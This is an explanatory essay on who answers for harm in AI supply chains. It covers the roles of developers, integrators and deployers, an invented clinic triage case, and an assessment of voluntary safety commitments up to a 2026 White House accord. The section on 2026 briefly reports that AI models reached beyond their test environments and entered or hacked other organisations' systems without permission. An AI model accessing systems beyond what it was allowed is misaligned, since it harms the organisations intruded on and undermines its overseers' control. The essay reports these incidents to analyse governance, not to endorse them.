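# Who answers for harm in AI value chains: voluntary safety commitments, public accountability and corporate liability

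## The companies behind an AI product, and what it means to answer for harm

An AI value chain consists of all the organisations involved in making, supplying and using an AI system, together with the contracts and technical services that link them. Someone who asks a hospital's chatbot about chest pain deals only with the hospital. But a software firm may have built the chatbot, a larger company may have trained the language model inside it, a cloud business may run the model on its computers, and contractors may have labelled the training data. If the advice is wrong and the person is harmed, it is often unclear which of these organisations has to explain what happened and which has to pay.

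The law already deals with long supply chains for cars and medicines. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, finds that AI has much in common with other digital technologies but differs in how fast models change, how hard it is to specify what they do, and how many uses a single model can have.

### From the data centre to the patient

In Brown's example of a short chain, a company develops a tool that examines lung X-rays for signs of cancer. It buys a voice-recognition model from another firm so that doctors can dictate their comments, and sells the combined product to a hospital in Britain's National Health Service. Even this short chain concerns several regulators, because separate authorities oversee medical device safety, personal data and the quality of hospital care.

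Chains tend to be longer when they start from a general-purpose model, which is one that its maker did not train for any particular task. The table lists the usual roles. "Upstream" means closer to the making of the model, and "downstream" means closer to its use.

| Role | What it can see | What it can change | Whom it has a contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of data and computing power | The data or workloads they handle, seldom the finished product | The quality, price and supply of what they sell | The developer, sometimes companies further down |
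| Developer: trains the model | Training data, test results, known weaknesses; little about particular uses | The model, its safeguards and the terms of access | Its suppliers and its direct customers |
| Modifier: further trains or alters another company's model | Its own data and tests, seldom how the original model came about | How the model behaves in a given task or field | The developer or a platform, and its own customers |
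| Integrator: builds someone else's model into a product | Its own instructions, interface and tests, and the model's answers | What goes into the model, what the user sees, what checks surround it | The developer, modifier or platform, and the deployer |
| Deployer: uses the system in its own activity, such as a clinic or bank | The people affected and the way its staff really work | Whether to use the system, for what, and who checks it | The integrator, and often the people it serves |
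| User or person affected | Their own case and the answer they get | What they tell the system, and sometimes whether to follow it | The deployer, or nobody |

Companies often fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI both trains models and runs a chatbot on them. A company can also license a model from someone other than its developer. The paper's dataset includes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

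The modifier's role is the hardest to define. Modifiers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on new examples. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), a company can do this without knowing how the original model was made, and without the developer knowing. Afterwards, nobody can cleanly separate the developer's part of the model from the modifier's, so if it gives a wrong answer, there is no faulty part to remove and examine, as an engineer could with a car's failed brakes.

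### Models on the developer's servers, and models anyone can download

How much a developer can see and change after release depends on how it supplies the model. Many businesses use commercial models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet. The integrator's software sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that the developer therefore keeps control of the model, and can correct, change or withdraw it at will, while customers use it in products of every kind. According to the paper, the developer's contracts usually reserve the right to make these changes, and smaller customers must take or leave standard terms that commonly disclaim responsibility for whatever happens through the service.

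Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies and cannot recall them. A correction reaches only those who choose to install it, and anyone who modifies the model can remove its safeguards through further training. The contract, if there is one, is a licence that comes with the files. Downstream businesses that run their own copies do have an advantage, because they know the model will stay the same until they decide to change it. Customers of a hosted service often cannot count on that.

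Wang and colleagues argue that developers should not escape responsibility for downstream harm, partly because they keep control over the systems they release. This reason is strong for hosted models, but for open-weight models it applies to the decision to release and to very little afterwards.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often confuse responsibility with liability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) bases it on two criteria, one causal and one volitional. Roughly, a person is responsible for an outcome if their conduct contributed to it and they did not act under compulsion or unavoidable ignorance. Someone can therefore offer an excuse that disputes the causal criterion, such as "it would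 have happened without me", or the volitional one, such as "I could not have known".

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but Cobbe and colleagues apply the same idea to companies. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not occur, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

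Transparency therefore falls short of accountability. Publishing test results makes a developer transparent, but does not by itself make it answerable to anyone. The developer is accountable if a regulator can demand an explanation of those results and order a change. Bovens allows that an actor may take on the obligation to explain itself voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit. So a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to, can be a source of accountability under his definition. Whether it is depends on whether anybody can question the company about the promise and what happens to the company if its answers are poor.

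Liability is a legal duty to pay for, or otherwise remedy, harm to another.

Moral responsibility, accountability and liability can each occur without the other two. Suppose an engineer notices that a model recommends dangerous drug doses for children and keeps quiet to meet a launch date, but a colleague happens to fix the fault before release. The engineer is morally responsible for the silence, but nobody has suffered a loss to claim for, and perhaps no one will ever ask about it. Now suppose a clinic's software ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, and a nurse catches the mistake in time. The clinic is accountable because a health inspectorate can make it explain itself and change its procedures. But it owes no compensation, and it may deserve no blame if it chose and tested the software with care. Finally, in many American states, a shop that sells a sealed appliance with a hidden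 fault owes damages to a customer whom the appliance burns. The shop is liable even though it did nothing wrong, and it does not have to justify its conduct to the court because its conduct is not at issue.

The shop's case is one of strict liability, which means the defendant is liable for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. The injured person still has to prove the harm and its cause, and usually a defect as well if the claim is about a product. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. What care is reasonable depends a good deal on which harms the defendant could have foreseen.

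Contract differs from both because it binds only those who agreed to it. Companies in a chain use contracts to decide in advance which of them will bear a loss, for instance by capping damages or promising reimbursement. A third party, here an injured person who has no contract with any company in the chain, usually cannot sue on those terms. Regulation sets duties before any harm occurs and gives a public authority the power to enforce them with fines or orders. A fine goes to the state and does not compensate the victim. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to legal roles, such as "provider" and "deployer", that only partly match the roles in the table.

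### Many hands, and how far each can see

Thompson called this recurring difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means, and preferred to examine each person's part.

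Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She argued that because teams and companies build software, often with components that others wrote, people find it easy to avoid answering for the result. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends her analysis to machine learning and sets out the four barriers to accountability she identified: many hands are involved, people dismiss bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. Cobbe and colleagues find the last barrier in today's hosted services, where developers keep more control than software vendors had in the 1990s but still disclaim liability.

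When many people inside one organisation contribute to a harm, courts can treat the organisation itself as the actor, as Bovens explains, and need not work out which employee did what. This does not work for a value chain, which contains many organisations and has no head who could answer for all of them. A court could still make each company answer for the whole loss, but that would ignore large differences in what each one did, an objection Bovens makes about individuals. Or it could judge each company by its own contribution, which is fairer but requires somebody to find out what each one contributed.

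Cobbe and colleagues write that a single organisation may still be the right one to pursue, but that identifying it has become much less straightforward. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell reads them as making a stronger claim, that there is often no single entity that one may legitimately hold accountable.

One reason is that each company can see only part of the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A company generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms those deal with in turn, but it may know nothing about the rest. The developer cannot foresee all the settings in which customers will use its model, and customers lack information about how the developer trained and tested it. In many cases, then, no one knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably. This is a serious objection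 to any law that requires one company in the chain to produce a complete risk assessment.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before whatever the user types. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but sees only those it added, even though the model's answer depends on all of them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the business that uses the system. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and so appear only in use. A duty to disclose would help when a supplier withholds information, but would do little about risks that no supplier has noticed.

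Wang and colleagues set out the case for caution in holding companies liable for harm they did not know about. Foreseeability limits legal liability in most settings, and nobody holds telephone manufacturers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. A developer of a general-purpose model can make a similar argument about many of its customers' products. But Cobbe and colleagues argue that large suppliers arrange their chains to keep control and shed legal risk, and that they could find out more about what happens further along the chain if they had to. They could ask customers what they intend to do, as banks must, or monitor how customers use the service, though either measure would reveal only another step or two of the chain. Reed and colleagues would have regulators look at each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. That seems the better approach,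 since it separates companies that could not have known from those that deliberately avoided finding out.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but almost always saw preventing it as a job for someone else in the chain. One of them, far upstream, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstration systems for machine translation did not think it was his job to fix biased output, and held the client who deploys the service ultimately responsible. A technical lead at a firm with defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

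Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each team can ignore the insides of the others. There are sound engineering reasons for modularity, but it also accustoms people to ignoring whatever lies beyond their own part, including the people the finished product may hurt. Widder and Nafus noticed that interviewees often slipped into the passive voice when describing choices they could have made differently. The sample was small, the researchers found some of it through their own contacts, and the interviews predate ChatGPT, so we can learn from them how engineers can come to reason this way, but not how many do so now.

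### Who depends on whom

Companies in a chain do not depend on each other equally. A start-up whose product depends on one developer's model needs that developer far more than the developer needs the start-up, and Cobbe and colleagues trace the developer's bargaining power to this imbalance. In November 2026 Cen and colleagues published a dataset that provides some figures on it. They ran web searches on 36 large model suppliers for each month from November 2022 to October 2026 and collected more than 13,000 documents. They then used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations described in the documents, and checked 50 of these by hand. Forty-five were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and for the other four they could no longer check the source.

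Among the 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth held 80% of the ties. Cen and colleagues compared parts of the industry using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's share. Its reciprocal is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same figure. That number is about 18 for chips and computing power (in a network of 740 companies), about 28 for models (1,204 companies) and about 38 for data (559 companies), which makes computing power the most concentrated of the three.

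The trend in concentration is less clear. The top tenth's share fell during 2023 and has drifted upward since, and Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. But the number of equally connected companies has also drifted upward, which suggests that concentration is falling. Both measures could have risen because more companies now have just one or two ties each.

All of these figures count publicly reported relationships, so a billion-dollar chip order counts the same as a small pilot project. Cen and colleagues expect that measuring shares of revenue would show more concentration. But a search that starts from 36 large model suppliers will make those suppliers look central, and it misses private deals and most sources in other languages. Even with these limits, the data show that a few companies are involved in a great many products, so a fault in their systems or a clause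 in their standard terms can affect many of them. The data cannot show what any particular start-up could have negotiated with these companies.

### A clinic, its software and a patient

In an invented case, developer M trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it through its own servers. Start-up I builds the model into a triage assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them how soon they need care. Clinic C puts the assistant on its website. A public health service pays C for its work, and the patients have no contract with C, I or M.

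A patient with a serious infection describes an unusual set of symptoms to the assistant, which replies that an appointment in three days will do. The patient follows the advice, the infection spreads, and the patient is left permanently disabled. Care and lost earnings come to €1,000,000.

M's staff knew from internal tests that the model tended to underrate urgency when a serious illness caused unusual symptoms. M had promised in a voluntary safety policy to disclose serious weaknesses in its models, but its public documentation contained only a general warning against medical use without professional review. M's staff also knew from I's sign-up that it made health software, but they had never heard of C. Three weeks before the incident, M replaced the model with a newer version and told its customers by email.

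I's staff had read the general warning, and in their manual they instructed clinics to have a nurse check every piece of advice. They had tested the assistant on several hundred past cases with good results, but few of those cases were unusual, and they did not repeat the tests when the new version arrived. They did not know about M's internal findings. In the system prompt, they instructed the model to ask few questions because patients tended to abandon long questionnaires.

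C's managers knew that on busy evenings the nurses let the assistant's advice go out without reading it, but neither supplier knew this. The managers did not know whose model the assistant used, and they had seen no test results from either company.

A fuller warning from M, wider tests at I or a quick check by a nurse at C might have sent the patient to hospital that evening. A different company holds the evidence for each possibility. M has its internal test results, I has the system prompt and its own test records, and C has the staff rota for that night.

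## What AI companies have promised, and how far they have kept it

In the invented clinic case, Developer M promised in a voluntary policy to disclose serious weaknesses in its models, then kept quiet about one. Whether anyone can hold a company accountable for such a promise depends on details that companies often leave vague. Bovens defines accountability in terms of an actor, a forum and possible consequences, which suggests five questions about any commitment: who makes it, to whom, what conduct it covers, who checks that conduct, and what happens if the company breaks the commitment.

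The table applies these questions to the main commitments since 2023. Most of these commitments concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

| Commitment | Who promises | To whom | What conduct | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 companies | The US government | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | Nobody in particular | No penalty |
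| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | The British and South Korean governments, and the public | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk, hold back a model that exceeds them | Mainly the company itself | No penalty |
| Companies' own safety policies, from 2023 | Each company separately | The public | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as these grow | The company, sometimes with outsiders it invites | No fixed penalty, and the company can rewrite the policy |
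| Pre-release access scheme, June 2026 | Any developer that opts in | The US government | Give the government access to its strongest models before release | The government | A developer can stay out |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Six companies | The US president and the public | Four layers of controls and audits | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No enforcement mechanism announced |

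In none of these cases does an authority with the power to punish a company check whether it has kept its promise.

### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first set of promises to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the companies agreed to.

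Two of the eight commitments concern the safety of products. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the company "red-team" their models, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests were to cover chemical, biological and nuclear threats, hacking, autonomous behaviour and risks to society. They also promised to share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

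Two more commitments deal with security. Companies would protect the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy) and would encourage outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying them rewards known as bug bounties.

The remaining four fall under public trust. Companies promised to develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do and which uses suit them, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Some of these promises are very easy to keep. Any large technology company could probably point to some initiative to "foster the education and training of students and workers".

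The promises covered less than their publicity suggested. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Under most natural readings, a company that never surpassed GPT-4 had therefore committed to nothing. In September the White House changed the wording for new signatories, so that the promises applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the promises the companies had made to Biden's White House.

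### Scoring the companies on what they publish

Nobody had the job of checking compliance, so Wang, Huang and colleagues checked it themselves. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company scored a point on an indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence that it did what the excerpt described. They scored 16 companies, making 480 decisions in total.

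For each company, they first collected the obvious documents, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They then ran an automated search for every combination of company and indicator, and read the results. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding press reports, leaks and outside analyses because they thought a company should be able to control its own score.

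OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 54%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. Companies that had signed early also tended to do better. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and all of the 16 companies except Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored zero.

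A zero in this exercise means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The 17% therefore does not measure how many companies leave their weights unprotected. It is also low partly because several signatories mostly do not develop models and had few weights to guard.

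The score can also overstate how well a company is doing. A company earns a point for having some version of a practice, whether feeble or thorough. There is also no measurement from before July 2023, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the promises changed what companies did. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

The scores measure how much an informed outsider could confirm, and by that measure the average is poor. A research team went through hundreds of documents more than a year after all but one of the companies had signed, and could confirm little more than half of what the companies had promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no means of monitoring them. They recommend that companies publish a report within six months of making a promise, stating what they have done about each part of it and what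 they would have done anyway.

Evidence about quality has to come from other sources and is more anecdotal. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* collected some of it a year after the first companies signed. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, thought that most of them were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's excluded problems with its models altogether. Stein-Perlman counted that as a failure, but conceded that the promise was so loosely worded that such a programme "arguably complies".

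The same article relayed a whistleblower's account, first published in the *Washington Post*, that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no score cannot show this, because OpenAI could truthfully report that it had tested the model.

According to Stein-Perlman, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which is arguably a precursor. There was no independent body to decide whether that was good enough.

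### Seoul, and the policies companies write for themselves

In May 2024 companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The first 16 signatories included firms from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds above which it would consider severe risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Companies have made no other joint promise that commits them in advance to stopping.

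Each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

Companies had a mixed record even on the simplest part, publishing a framework on time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in the months after the Paris summit, when there were 20 signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would have a revised version within three months, but didn't release it until August.

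Google had a framework, but faced a dispute over what its promise of openness required. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the March version had been experimental. The dispute depended on whether an experimental release to the public counts as deployment, and the Seoul text doesn't appoint anyone to decide that.

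Some developers had already written their own frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the summit. Under all three, the company lists dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches a given level of ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. These policies are far more specific than the White House commitments, so outsiders can more easily notice when a company changes its commitments.

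Companies have also revised their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, leaving it to other company policies.

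Anthropic's change went further. Its 2023 policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment. Its leaders argued that the world might be no safer if one careful developer stopped while its competitors carried on. The new policy required more disclosure than the old one, adding regular public reports on risk, some of them with outside review.

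In 2018 Google publicly promised that its AI would not be used for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

A company can revise a commitment without breaching it, and it would be odd to hold a company forever to tests it designed in 2023. Some revisions reflect what companies have learned about how hard it is to measure dangerous abilities. But a promise to stop is easy to keep while a company's models are weak, and becomes much harder to keep at about the point where it might protect someone. If the company can rewrite the promise then, outsiders cannot safely rely on it. This is a particular problem for integrators and deployers, who may have chosen a developer partly because of its published policy and have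 no say when the policy changes.

### Two federal schemes in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit their strongest models for government review before release. President Biden's order had required developers to report the results of safety tests, until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the policy as returning to where it started within 17 months, though review is now voluntary. CGTN (2026) reported that companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days.

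This scheme provides a better outside check than the others because it lets people from outside the company examine the model itself while there is still time to fix it. However, a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but told CGTN that the government also needs the power to block a release that threatens national security.

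The latest commitment followed a summer of embarrassing incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of technology companies met at the White House and signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

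Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 promises, are not among the signatories. The wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and, for the end of the fourth point, in the summary by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

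1. They implement "robust internal controls" to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues what its developer intends), both in training and in deployment. The controls deal with areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. They empower an internal team to ensure that all of the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and that the company remedies any problems.
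3. They work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. They designate an "independent committee of the board of directors". It oversees the teams that operate the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports, and ensures that the company remedies the problems they identify.

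The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

Companies had already promised outside testing of their models in 2023, and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that they already did, or had already promised, several of the things in the accord. The board committee and the outside check on the company's controls, as well as on its models, are more substantial additions and could matter. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported on company emails suggesting that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing, and that staff had raised security concerns months before the company's models hacked into outside systems (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A safety team is better placed if it can take such a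 warning to independent directors, and not only to the executives who want to launch.

The phrase "as intended" is a serious weakness, though, because the company decides what it intends its controls to do. If its monitoring system checks one conversation in a thousand, an auditor could find that the system operates as intended and that the company has kept its promise. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, similarly objects that the accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Common standards from the signatories' meetings might eventually narrow that freedom, but the same companies would write them.

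The four points also do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to any government. The reports go to the board. Wang, Huang and colleagues had identified the same gap in the 2023 commitments, and it would make their scoring method even harder to apply to the new ones.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump talked of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise, and of naming someone to oversee the agreement. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord's four points do not give any such body the right to question a company or see an auditor's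 report.

### The case for letting companies police themselves

People who favour voluntary commitments often argue first that companies can make them quickly. Seven companies made promises in July 2023, within months of the first public alarm about chatbots, whereas Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law on frontier models. Laws can also go out of date. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters after the September meeting that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the earlier recommendations of a House task force on AI.

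They also value flexibility. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' account of the argument, companies that act voluntarily can try different ways of reaching the same goal and follow one approach across countries with different laws. They can also focus on safety rather than on limiting legal risk, as a regulated company might. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He also promised not to stifle a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. His adviser David Sacks said the accord showed the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

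The libertarian Cato Institute takes a similar view with more reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and calls it "in many ways a positive step", but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Voluntary promises can serve as a trial run for legislation. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments let policymakers see early versions of possible rules in practice. The accord's signatories wrote that it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as a start.

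California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is a good example for the argument that voluntary commitments serve as a trial run for legislation. The act, which California passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had first written voluntarily. Legislators would have found it much harder to require such a document if nobody had ever produced one. But a trial is useful only if somebody records the results, and nobody did so for the White House commitments until a group of academics investigated. A legislator who wanted to know which forms of red-teaming had worked would have learned little from those commitments.

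Speed was a more convincing argument for voluntary commitments in 2023 than it is now. A quick promise makes sense as a stopgap while legislators work, and the first signatories described their commitments as lasting until regulation arrived. Three years later, the president still opposed federal legislation and was offering a new set of promises in its place. If, as Speaker Johnson's remark suggests, technical change can make a task force's report obsolete, it can do the same to a voluntary commitment that uses GPT-4 as its reference point.

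Developers know their models best, which is a good reason to have them do much of the testing but a weaker reason to let them decide whether they have passed. Chris Painter of METR, which does such testing professionally, told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary tests could not suffice indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary. How well outside auditors could do that job depends heavily on what access they get and who pays them.

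The deeper disagreement is about incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. An economist would say that the companies take too many risks because they do not bear all the consequences themselves. A promise does not change who bears the consequences, and it relies on the company's conscience and its fear of a bad reputation.

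Reputation gives companies some reason to keep their promises. The developers under the closest public scrutiny had the highest scores in the study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, although larger companies may just publish more. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also cites a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. But public pressure works best on famous companies and visible failures. A start-up that most patients have never heard of has little reputation to lose, and a model's tendency to underrate an unusual infection may never make the news. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revisions also suggest that competition can outweigh reputation when keeping a promise would mean falling behind.

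On the evidence so far, voluntary commitments have been good at getting companies to put promises in writing but less good at making them keep those promises. Regulation could therefore reasonably start from these commitments, but they are a poor substitute for it.

### What full compliance would leave open

Almost all of these promises concern how developers test a model, guard it, report on it and decide whether to release it. Even if every company kept them all, they would have little to do with the integrator that builds the model into a product, or with the deployer that uses the product with patients or customers.

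The White House commitment on public reporting comes closest to helping companies downstream. When a developer reports a model's limitations and its suitable and unsuitable uses, integrators can use that information, but they do not have to read the report or pass it on to a clinic. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that some promises did not suit even the companies that signed them, given their place in the supply chain, and they recommend separate commitments for different layers.

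The signatories of the Joint Commitment declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This division of labour leaves out the risks that appear only when several companies' technologies interact. In the clinic case, each company could say that it had looked after its own part by its own standards, even though nobody would have checked how the parts worked together.

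Compliance would still have done some good there, because the disclosure M promised might have led I to test more unusual cases. The Joint Commitment would have been less likely to help, because its controls centre on hacking, weapons and similar dangers. The list is open-ended, but a developer could easily satisfy the commitment without examining how its model handles triage.

The commitments offer almost nothing once harm has happened. No developer agrees in them to compensate an injured person, carry insurance, or reimburse a customer who has had to pay. Defenders can fairly reply that compensation is a job for the courts, but the companies do not treat the law on this as settled. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its stock market flotation prospectus, which leaked in the week of the accord, and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm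 from chatbots.

So the patient's €1,000,000 loss would still be uncompensated even if M had signed and honoured every document in the table. Unless a court treats one of the promises as binding in itself, the patient has to find some other legal duty that M, I or C has broken.

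## When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

In most legal systems, the patient in the clinic case cannot sue developer M for breaking its promise to disclose serious weaknesses, even though the broken promise looks like the easiest part of the claim.

### Why a promise to the public is not a contract

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The public gave M nothing for its policy. Many other European legal systems don't require consideration, but their courts still ask whether the company intended to be legally bound, and the word "voluntary" suggests that it did not.

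Even a proper contract between M and a government would probably give the patient no right to enforce it. An outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give outsiders that right, and courts are reluctant to find that intention when the outsider is any member of the public. The classic American case is *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). A water company had contracted with a city in New York to supply its fire hydrants, but it failed to provide enough pressure during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the warehouse's owner could not recover from the company. Although the company had made a specific promise to the city and taken payment for it, it had never agreed to be liable to every resident for losses that might ruin it.

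AI companies' promises are also vague. A court has to be able to tell what would count as a breach, but M could argue that a tendency to underrate unusual infections is an ordinary limitation, not a "serious weakness". Because M wrote the policy, it could also have withdrawn the promise the day before the patient used the system.

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a promise that was not part of a bargain if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The doctrine might help start-up I if the company can show that it tested fewer unusual cases because it counted on M to report problems. The patient had never heard of M and so did not rely on its promise.

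### Other routes to a legal duty

A promise can still have legal effects outside contract law. The table sets out the main routes in American law.

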